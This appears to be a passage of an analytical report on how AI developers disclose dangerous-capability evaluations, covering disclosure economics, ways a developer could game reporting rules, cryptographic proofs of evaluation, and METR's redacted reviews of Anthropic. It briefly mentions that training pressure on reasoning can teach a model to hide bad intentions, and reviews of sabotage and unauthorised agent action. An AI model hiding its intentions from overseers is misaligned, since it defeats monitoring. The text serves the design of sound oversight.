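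The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, set out its case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed the framework only "very partly". In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release the most important documents, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement in September.

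Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records the government withheld: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government claimed the exemption for confidential commercial information for the messages, because it had chosen the partners from customer lists it received in confidence. For the framework, it cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice, but not the protection of developers' trade secrets.

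Concern about what competitors can infer wouldn't be a good reason to keep the reporting rule secret. Inferential privacy assumes that competitors know the rule, so publishing it doesn't weaken the protection. Secrecy also makes the government's decisions harder to interpret. When a company releases a model, the public can't tell whether the model passed the tests, whether the company changed it after a bad result, or whether the framework covered it at all. The case for classifying the test questions is stronger, because developers could otherwise train their models on them.

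The refusal still revealed a little. In a records lawsuit, the government has to list what it is withholding, and this list includes messages about early access dated between 25 June and 17 September. A competitor could compare those dates with public releases, much as dprkay did with METR's unnamed models. Filings on a fixed schedule would reveal less than messages sent whenever a new model is ready.

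Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a more open federal system. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter and after any material change, and the government would publish an aggregate report once a year. Combining results gives each developer limited protection because there are so few developers. Suppose five developers each submit one model like those in the two-recipe example, and the government publishes only how many cross the threshold. If three do, an outsider's confidence that any particular developer used recipe A rises to 56%. A developer whose own model didn't cross would put the figure at 65% for each of the others. If all five cross, the figure is 80%, the same as if every developer had published its plain result.

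## Why a developer would follow the rule, and how to check

The reporting rules assume that a developer wants the regulator to know how dangerous its model is and will follow the rule it announced. A real developer also wants a favourable verdict. It usually knows the evaluation result before anyone else, and it has a respectable reason to withhold that result, since publishing may help competitors.

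### When silence counts as bad news

If a developer can prove its result but doesn't have to publish it, readers should assume the worst about anything it withholds, as Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed.

Suppose a hacking test has five equally likely scores, 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, where a higher score means more danger. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would expect a score of 50, so developers with 0 or 25 would do better by publishing. The average among those still silent would then be 75, so a developer with 50 would publish too. That would raise the average to 87.5, so a developer with 75 would also publish. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only a developer with 100 has no reason to publish, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence.

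Competitors can draw inferences from silence in the same way. In the two-recipe example, if developers publish whenever their models are safe, silence means that a model is dangerous, so a competitor can be 80% confident that the developer used recipe A. Publishing nothing protects the recipe only if the developer would also have published nothing about a safe model.

Unravelling depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has a result. Dye (1985) studied firms that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and only half of developers, chosen at random, ran the test. Out of 100 developers, the 25 with a safe result publish it and the other 75 stay silent. Of those 75 models, 50 are dangerous, so silence raises the regulator's probability of danger to 67%, rather than the 100% it would reach if every developer had run the test. A fixed list of compulsory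 tests would stop developers from excusing their silence by saying they had not run the test.

### How a trade secret can cover a bad result

Verrecchia (1983) showed that a cost of disclosure also stops unravelling. In his model, as *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarizes it, a manager publishes information above some threshold of quality and withholds information below it, because publishing is costly. The cost is often interpreted as competitors benefiting from what they learn.

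Suppose a regulator rates models from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (safe), all ratings are equally likely, and publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points. Developers below 20 then stay silent, and the regulator gives each of them the group's average rating, which is 10. A developer at 20 is indifferent, since it gets 20 − 10 = 10 by publishing and 10 by staying silent. If the harm from publishing is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent and the regulator assumes 30. A silent developer with a rating of 55 then accepts a worse reputation to protect a secret, while one with a rating of 5 benefits from being in the same group, and both can truthfully say that publication would help competitors.

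A developer can also exaggerate the cost of publishing. If the true cost is 10 but the regulator believes it is 30, the developer gets a rating of 30 when it withholds a result, so it publishes only results above 40. The withheld results then average 20, ten points lower than the regulator thinks. The regulator could announce that it will treat every withheld result as a zero, which would lower the threshold to 10 at the true cost, but developers with valuable secrets would then have to reveal them or accept a zero they don't deserve.

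### Talking to two audiences at once

Some claims about a model, such as a summary of a redacted section, come with no evidence that outsiders can check. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) found that whether listeners can believe such claims depends on who else is listening.

Suppose a model is either strong or weak at hacking. The developer saves $3 million on safeguards if the regulator believes the model is weak. If customers believe it is strong, the developer earns $5 million when they are right and $1 million when they are wrong, because disappointed customers soon leave. In private, the developer would always tell the regulator "weak" and customers "strong", so neither should believe it. In public, both audiences hear the same statement, so the developer has to pick one. It gains more by saying "strong" if the model is strong ($5 million against $3 million)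 and "weak" if the model is weak ($3 million against $1 million), so both audiences can believe the public statement.

A second audience can also make a developer less honest. A developer facing an expected fine of $2 million for lying might admit a danger to the regulator in private, but deny it if a competitor would also hear the admission and that would cost the developer $3 million. A confidential channel helps in this case, but in the example with customers it would make the developer's claims less credible.

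Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game*, studied a firm that can prove its news but wants to impress investors without attracting a competitor. Suppose a developer's new training method is worth these amounts to it:

| | Method works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor doesn't copy it | $100 million | $20 million |
| Competitor copies it | $30 million | $10 million |

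The competitor copies the method if it thinks success is more likely than failure, and the developer wants investors to value the method as highly as possible. If outsiders give the method a 30% chance of success, silence keeps the competitor away and investors value the method at $44 million on average. Announcing a success would attract copying and reduce that value to $30 million, while announcing a failure would reduce it to $20 million. The developer can therefore stay silent whether the method succeeded or failed. If outsiders instead give the method a 70% chance, the competitor copies it after silence, and investors value it at only $24 million. A developer with a success now gains by announcing it, so outsiders again take silence as a sign of failure.

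Competition can encourage disclosure, because a developer has a weak case for redacting results to protect a method that rivals will pursue whatever it publishes.

### Choosing a rule that favours the developer

Making the developer announce its rule in advance doesn't solve the problem if the developer chooses the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out which rule someone in that position would choose. Their best-known example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation so that a judge convicts 60% of defendants, although the judge knows that only 30% are guilty.

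A developer could do something similar. Suppose the regulator allows a release only if the probability of danger is at most 20%, and 50 of 100 models are dangerous. Without a report, the regulator would block all of them, and with plain results it would allow the 50 safe ones. The developer instead announces that it will report "acceptable" for every safe model and for a randomly chosen quarter of the dangerous ones. A model reported as "acceptable" then has a 12.5/62.5 = 20% probability of being dangerous, so the regulator allows about 62 models. The regulator knows the rule and isn't fooled, but every model it allows carries the maximum risk it will accept, so by its own standards it is no better off than if it had blocked them all.

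A limit on leakage doesn't prevent this. Under the zero-leakage rule, 20 models get "does not cross" and 60 get "unresolved", and half of the unresolved models are dangerous. The developer could mix about 13 of the unresolved models, chosen at random, with the 20 safe ones and call the whole group "acceptable". A model in that group again has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator would allow 33 releases instead of 20. The new report is a garbling of a permitted one, so it reveals nothing about the recipe and would pass any check on ε. The regulator therefore also has to check that the rule is as informative as the limit allows.

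### How a developer could abuse "unresolved"

Now suppose the regulator has imposed the zero-leakage rule but nobody checks how the developer applies it. A developer can cheat in several ways without ever calling a dangerous model safe:

| What developers do | "Crosses" | "Unresolved" | Cleared as safe | Unresolved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
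| Redraw until they get the better report | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100% |
| Always claim to have used recipe A | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 100% |
| Follow the rule, then publish the result if an unresolved model is safe | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100% |

A developer always gains by claiming it used recipe A, because models from that recipe get the better report more often, whether they are dangerous or safe. A developer can honestly publish a safe result after a report of "unresolved", but doing so restarts the unravelling, because the regulator will suspect every developer that doesn't do the same.

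These tricks hide danger only from a regulator that treats "unresolved" more leniently than "crosses". They can also hurt the developer, because competitors who know that developers redraw, or publish safe results afterwards, can infer from any remaining "unresolved" that the recipe was A.

Statistics would expose a cheating developer only slowly. An honest developer reports "crosses" for 20% of its models whichever recipe it uses, so the chance that it goes 14 models in a row without reporting "crosses" is about 4%. At one model a quarter, the regulator would need three and a half years to become suspicious.

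### An evaluator who sees everything

The simplest remedy is to have a third-party evaluator, who sees both the recipe and the result, apply the rule. The regulator sets the rule and the evaluator makes the random draw, so the developer cannot redraw. In theory, this works as well as relying on an honest developer, provided the evaluator is honest, competent and correctly informed about the recipe.

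Checking that last condition requires unusual access, since an evaluator who only tests the finished model must rely on the developer's account of training. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. With that access, an evaluator could check the training records before applying a rule that depends on the recipe. Apollo, which tests models for hidden goals, wants these evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

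An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer might also favour it. The regulator could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the European Commission held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Competence is harder to arrange because, as Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator that works inside several rival companies holds all their recipes, so a leak from it could do more damage than a leak from any single developer.

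### Committing to the random draw

A developer can prove that it didn't redraw by fixing its random number in advance. It could do this as follows:

1. The developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the model's weights, the training records and a long secret random number. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint, and the developer can't later substitute different data that matches it.
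2. The regulator then publishes a random number of its own.
3. A fixed formula combines the two numbers into the draw, which the developer uses to write the report.
4. An auditor inspects the secret number and the records, checks them against the fingerprints and recalculates the report.

If the developer alone picked the draw, it could try different numbers until it liked the report. With a safe model from recipe B, it would need only four tries on average to get "does not cross". The number that the regulator supplies later prevents this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, takes the same precaution with the randomness in a model's replies by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

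The draw has to stay secret from competitors because publishing it would reveal the recipe for certain in 15% of cases. Three times in four, the draw requires the developer to report "unresolved" wherever the rule leaves a choice. A competitor that knew the draw had this result could conclude that the recipe was B if the report said "crosses", and A if it said "does not cross". The developer should therefore publish the fingerprint of its number but never the number itself.

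Publishing the full rule can also help competitors. The privacy limit assumes they already know the crossing rates, but if they don't, a table of reporting probabilities for each recipe would show them how the recipe affects danger. The developer could publish the possible reports and what each implies about danger, and show the table only to the auditor and the regulator.

A developer might still abandon a bad draw, or retrain the model slightly and ask for a new one. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) designs a proof system that assumes dishonest providers will retry and abandon proofs, and keeps their chance of success negligible even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. A reporting rule can't make success that unlikely, because lucky draws are common by design. The regulator should use a model's single draw for its minor revisions too, and treat a missing report as "crosses".

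### Secure hardware

A machine could replace the human evaluator. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, then sign a statement identifying the program that ran. A developer would load its encrypted weights and training records, and the evaluator would load its test questions. The program would run the test, make the draw, apply the rule and output only the report.

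This would hide the recipe from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. But as Song points out, both would then have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. It also works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The program would accept whatever training records the developer loaded, so somebody would still have to check that they were genuine.

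### Proving that a model got a score

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private inputs, which here are the model's weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first full demonstration for evaluations. The developer converts the model into a fixed list of arithmetic steps and publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It runs the test normally, then makes a proof for each answer that weights with that fingerprint produced it. It can publish all the proofs, which lets readers calculate the score but also shows them the answers, or it can wrap them in one further proof that reveals only the score. A user who later doubts that the same model is in service can challenge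 the developer to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the same fingerprint.

The time and storage required ruled this out for large models. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key, and the developer would need a proof for every token the model generated. Solberg reports that another 2024 system, zkLLM, handled a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference.

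In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and FlashProve's workload depends on the smaller number. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). One H100 GPU then processes about 110 tokens a second. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

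This is already practical for a multiple-choice test. A developer could produce the proofs for 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours on one GPU, but it would have to batch the requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 but only 17 for one request at a time. Solberg notes that a proof checks one token by default, the model's top choice after the given text, which is what a one-letter answer requires.

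Such proofs are much less suited to tests of dangerous abilities. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is far too short for a model that plans how to acquire a pathogen while using web search and research tools. It can optionally check every token of a longer answer, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't check random sampling. No such proof can confirm a biologist's opinion that a model saved an expert meaningful time.

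Later systems relax some of these limits, at a price:

| | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof | By design, but the formal argument is incomplete |

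Sable covers every token of a reply, random sampling and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A developer could reach that number with 20 tests of 1,000 questions each, so Sable suits open models or an auditor who may see the weights anyway.

Both FlashProve and Sable prove an integer version of the model, because exact proofs don't work with the rounding in ordinary GPU arithmetic. FlashProve's version picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text, and Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs at 13.7% of positions. These differences don't necessarily change a score much. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.6 points of the originals on a standard knowledge test. But in a long task, one different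 token can change everything that follows.

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, instead checks random samples of the computation the provider actually ran. With its default settings, a provider could get almost half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song also identifies a leak in systems that prove an integer version of the computation. An honest provider can't produce a proof when the integer version disagrees with what actually ran. These failures depend on the model's hidden internal state, so someone who sends enough requests can learn about that state from them, much as a regulator learns from a developer's silence.

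### What a true score still reveals

Pogorelec describes another use for FlashProve. An outside evaluator normally can't tell whether the model it tested is the one customers get, and matching fingerprints would show that it is. But developers often test dangerous abilities on a version without trained-in refusals. If that version's weights differ from the public model's, the fingerprints won't match, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's explanation of how the two are related.

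A proof doesn't make up for a weak test either, since it is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues write. A developer could also prove ten scores and publish only the best one, unless it had committed to the list of tests beforehand.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights but not what the score implies about training, which is the more important limit for privacy. South and colleagues' proofs also reveal the general type of model. In the two-recipe example, a proof that the model crosses the threshold leaves a competitor 80% confident in recipe A, just as the plain result does. The proof may even increase the leak. A competitor that thought the developer's unproved claim had a one-in-four chance of being false would be only 65% confident in recipe A, and the proof would raise that to 80%.

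A developer could avoid this by proving instead that the published report follows from the announced rule, given the committed weights, recipe and random number. Readers would then know that "unresolved" was the correct report without learning the result. For a multiple-choice test and a simple rule, this adds little computation, because looking up a report in a table takes far less than running the model.

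FlashProve and similar systems prove what a model computed, but not how the developer trained it. A developer could therefore commit to false training records that list "recipe A" and then prove that it had followed the rule. An evaluator with access to the training would have to confirm the recipe before the developer committed to it.

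## Voluntary reporting today compared with the optimal rules

Developers in 2026 publish scores and verdicts, remove what they consider sensitive, and sometimes let an outside evaluator read the removed parts. METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented case of an evaluator seeing much more than it could publish. Developers don't randomize their reports or promise a limit on leakage.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

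METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

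Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

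METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

The published evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

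METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

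### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. Under the transparency approach METR set out on 14 October, METR could still tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It did this in a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

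Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

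Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. But other experts could have weighed those interpretations themselves. Anthropic did let METR publish the scores of unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, those scores make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, which one could argue from public models alone.

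METR also disclosed two potential conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's willingness to criticise redactions could also affect its future access to companies.

### A factor of 2 in public and in private

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than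 "less than two".

The difference mattered for the safety verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public wording would have had less reason to suspect this.

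The vaguer wording doesn't seem to have protected any secret. A rival that learns the estimate is 1.97 rather than "below 2" knows a little more about Anthropic's progress and nothing about its methods. Anthropic could have redacted the figure from METR's review but didn't, so at least by November it evidently saw no need to hide the number.

Outsiders had also been trying to estimate the speed-up from other published figures. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, the company's research may not have doubled in speed,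 because experiments still have to wait for training runs.

Published figures for the speed-up differ partly because they measure different things:

| Period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) | Heavy users' own estimates of AI's effect on their work |
| Spring 2026 | 4 | Reported effect of Mythos on productivity |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
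| August 2026 | Below 2 | Speed of Anthropic's research |
| October 2026 | 12 | Average answer in informal staff polls about their own work |
| October 2026 | 1.9 | Rate of improvement in AECI scores |

The late-2025 figures come from a system card discussed by the forum user wunan, who suspected that staff had overestimated the benefit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the fourfold figure means. If it means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, the author considers it very unlikely. A definition would have helped regulators interpret the figure without necessarily revealing anything about training.

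### How the terms of METR's reviews changed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports three times before. Over a year, the company gave up its power to block a review, but its redactions came to matter much more:

| METR's review | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
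| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Redaction, and a general veto on publication | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026, on automated research | Redaction, and a general veto on publication | Nothing |
| November 2026, on the speed of research | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The 2025 review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR judged how much Anthropic had redacted, whether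 its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR thought the redactions were reasonable. Only two were material to its assessment, both about differences between models. One was an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it combines spending and technique, both of which a competitor wants to know about. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public that it had shared such an estimate, but not the number itself. METR couldn't verify the number directly.

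The access also improved the report by revealing an error that a reader couldn't have found from the first draft alone. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone reading that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

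In March 2026, METR reviewed five redacted passages. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that publishing any of them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much, though the company could have released part of one with little harm to itself. METR also thought Anthropic should have labelled one redaction "operational security" as well as "public safety".

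Two months later, there were no redactions for METR to judge, but the evidence was weak. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so, mainly because none of 16 surveyed employees thought it could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", which could mean anything from impossible to almost even odds. Five of the 16 had originally given a higher answer, and when Anthropic followed up with them, one never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

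Judging by METR's statements, the redactions in its work with other developers have been less important. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what was omitted from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act without authorisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. The November assessment differed because it was about research itself, where the figures that provide evidence of danger are often also commercial secrets.

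### Five practices as reporting rules

None of these companies designed its reports with inferential privacy in mind. Each practice can still be treated as a reporting rule and judged by the same standards as the rules in the theory. The following comparison applies that theory to current practice:

| Practice | What the regulator loses | How far competitors' inference is limited | Is there a more informative rule that leaks no more? |
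|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | Nothing | Not at all, if extreme scores are possible | No |
| Verdict without evidence | The means to check it | Only by how strongly the recipe affects the verdict | Yes, if some of the evidence is unrelated to the recipe |
| Threshold statement | The distance from the threshold | Often well for safe models, poorly for dangerous ones | Yes, in theory |
| Evaluator's judgement | The chance to weigh the evidence itself | Not by any stated amount | Possibly, if the evaluator knows the recipe |
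| Case-by-case redaction | The removed material, and sometimes the reason for its removal | Not at all, if the choice depends on the recipe | Often, by redacting the same sections every time |

Publishing exact scores satisfies no finite ε in the earlier example, where scores were normally distributed and averaged 60 under recipe A and 40 under recipe B. A score of 65 was 20 times as likely under A as under B, a score of 80 is about 400 times as likely, and the ratio grows without limit as the score rises. Publishing exact scores may still be the right policy if competitors can run the same test themselves.

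### Verdicts without the evidence

Suppose the developer in the two-recipe example publishes "crosses the threshold" and redacts all the evidence. Redaction can prevent further leakage from the evidence, but if competitors believe the verdict, it alone still raises their confidence in recipe A from 50% to 80%.

Withholding the evidence can also harm the regulator more than the competitor. Suppose that, without evidence, the regulator sees a 25% chance that the verdict is wrong, so it is only 75% sure of the danger. A rival that has trained similar models may fully believe the verdict and end up 80% confident in the recipe. The regulator has then lost a quarter of its certainty to protect a secret that the verdict has already partly revealed.

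Something similar may have happened in November. A rival could learn from METR's headline findings that growth in compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration and that AI assistance probably explained most of it. That is useful to a company deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on chips or on tools for its researchers. Leading rivals can also compare the findings with their own internal data, while Members of Parliament have nothing to compare them with. The redactions probably kept valuable details from competitors, such as which stage of training was improving fastest, but they could not hide the main result once METR had published it.

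A verdict is harder to trust when it comes without evidence, and no change of reporting rule can fix that. A verdict of "unresolved" would be just as hard to believe if nobody could check that the developer had followed the rule. But a developer can often publish evidence that has little to do with the recipe, such as how many people took part in a test, the questions they answered or the size of the errors.

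Readers who see an evaluator's judgement but not the evidence must rely on the evaluator's reputation. Suppose an evaluator is right 90% of the time, whichever recipe the developer used. The regulator is then 90% sure of the result, and the competitor is 74% sure of the recipe. If better access makes the evaluator right every time, these figures rise to 100% and 80%. So when an evaluator simply publishes its verdict, competitors can infer more about the recipe as the evaluator becomes more accurate.

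METR's comments can also reveal confidential information. In the March review, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR replied that, based on private information, the changes in scale and training were "plausibly significant enough" to undermine this argument. METR had reworded one point during Anthropic's review of the text to reveal less about those changes, but a competitor can still infer that they were probably not trivial. Suppose METR would make this objection after 80% of large changes and 20% of small ones. A competitor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the change was large would then raise that estimate to 80% after reading the objection. These percentages are hypothetical, and neither the company nor the evaluator could easily provide the real ones.

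### Threshold statements and near misses

A threshold statement can protect a safe model's recipe well. In the example with normal scores and a danger threshold of 70, about 84% of models from recipe A and nearly all models from recipe B stay below the threshold. "Does not cross" therefore lowers a competitor's confidence that the developer used recipe A only from 50% to 46%, while an exact score of 65 would raise it to 95%. But "crosses" is about 118 times as likely under A as under B, so it would raise that confidence to 99%. A developer that has published only reassuring statements may not realize how much its first alarming one will reveal.

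The regulator loses the ability to tell a near miss from a model nowhere near the threshold. METR made the same complaint about "not yet by a factor of 2". In theory, the developer can give the regulator some of this information without revealing any more about the recipe. It would use Xu and Zhao's two-stage construction, publishing the verdict first and then the model's percentile among models with the same recipe and verdict.

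For a model from recipe A that scores 65, the report would read "does not cross, 82nd percentile", which means a score of 65 under recipe A or 49 under B. The competitor's confidence in A stays at 46%, because each percentile is equally likely under either recipe once the verdict is known. The regulator, however, now puts the chance that the model is within five points of the threshold at 46%, compared with 8% after the plain statement.

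This report is strictly more informative than the threshold statement and reveals no more to competitors when it is published. But it shares the weakness of all percentile reports, since a competitor that later measures the score as 65 can identify the recipe for certain. This kind of report would suit an internal measure that outsiders can't reproduce, but a company can produce only one history of research progress, so it would have great difficulty estimating percentiles for something like a speed-up of 1.97.

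### When a redaction is itself a clue

Case-by-case redaction seems safe because someone looks at each passage and removes whatever would help a competitor. The danger is that the decision depends on the content. Suppose the developer considers recipe A its valuable secret and redacts the result whenever it would point towards A. In practice, it redacts the result of every dangerous model from recipe A and publishes everything else:

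| What readers see | Models out of 100 | Share that are dangerous | Share from recipe A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result redacted | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| "Crosses" | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| "Does not cross" | 50 | 0% | 20% |

A competitor that understands this policy learns the recipe for certain from half of the reports. If the developer had published every result, the competitor would never have been more than 80% sure of the recipe. Redaction therefore protects the recipe less well than full publication, and it doesn't hide the danger from a reader who knows the policy.

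Real redactions are less predictable, but they can still help a competitor infer the recipe. Suppose a developer redacts a passage about reinforcement learning in 60% of reports on recipe A and 20% of reports on recipe B. Seeing the redaction triples a competitor's odds on A. If the developer also reports "crosses", and the two clues are independent given the recipe, the odds rise to 12 to one, or a 92% probability of A. If the developer redacted the passage in every report, even when it contained nothing sensitive, the probability would return to the 80% implied by "crosses" alone.

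A developer could also redact without saying so. A competitor then has no visible redactions to interpret, but a regulator can't tell whether the report is complete. In 2025, METR valued that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, because this assured readers that the rest of the text was intact. Mowshowitz's favourable view of the August 2026 report depended on presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

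Withholding whole results at random doesn't help much either. If a developer published each result on a coin toss, a competitor would still reach 80% whenever a result appeared. This rule would need the same ε as publishing every result, but the regulator would learn only half as often. Under inferential privacy, the developer should either publish every result or blur the results in a way that uses the recipe. A developer that cared only about average leakage could reasonably disagree.

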